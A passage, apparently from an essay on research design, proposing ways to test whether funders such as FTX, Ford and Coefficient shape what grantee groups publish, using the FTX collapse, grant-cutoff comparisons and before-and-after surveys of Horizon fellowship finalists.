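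The collapse of FTX in November 2022 offers another comparison, because groups that relied on Bankman-Fried's money lost it almost overnight for reasons unrelated to what they had published. If donors mostly choose people who already agree with them, those groups should have gone on saying much the same things with fewer staff, but if donors change what people say, the groups should have drifted toward whatever their next funder wanted. A fair test would compare them with effective altruist groups that had never taken FTX money, because the scandal also damaged effective altruism's reputation.

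The best evidence would come from comparing groups that a foundation ranked just above its cutoff for a grant with those it ranked just below, because they are probably very similar apart from the money. If their publications diverge over the next few years, the grant is the most likely reason. If their publications already differed before the decision, the foundation was choosing groups it agreed with. Researchers could use the same method for the Horizon fellowship by asking all finalists about AI risk before the selection and again two years later.

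Foundations rarely publish the names of groups they turned down, and those groups might not want to be named. But Ford and Coefficient could show the rankings to outside researchers who promised to keep the names private.
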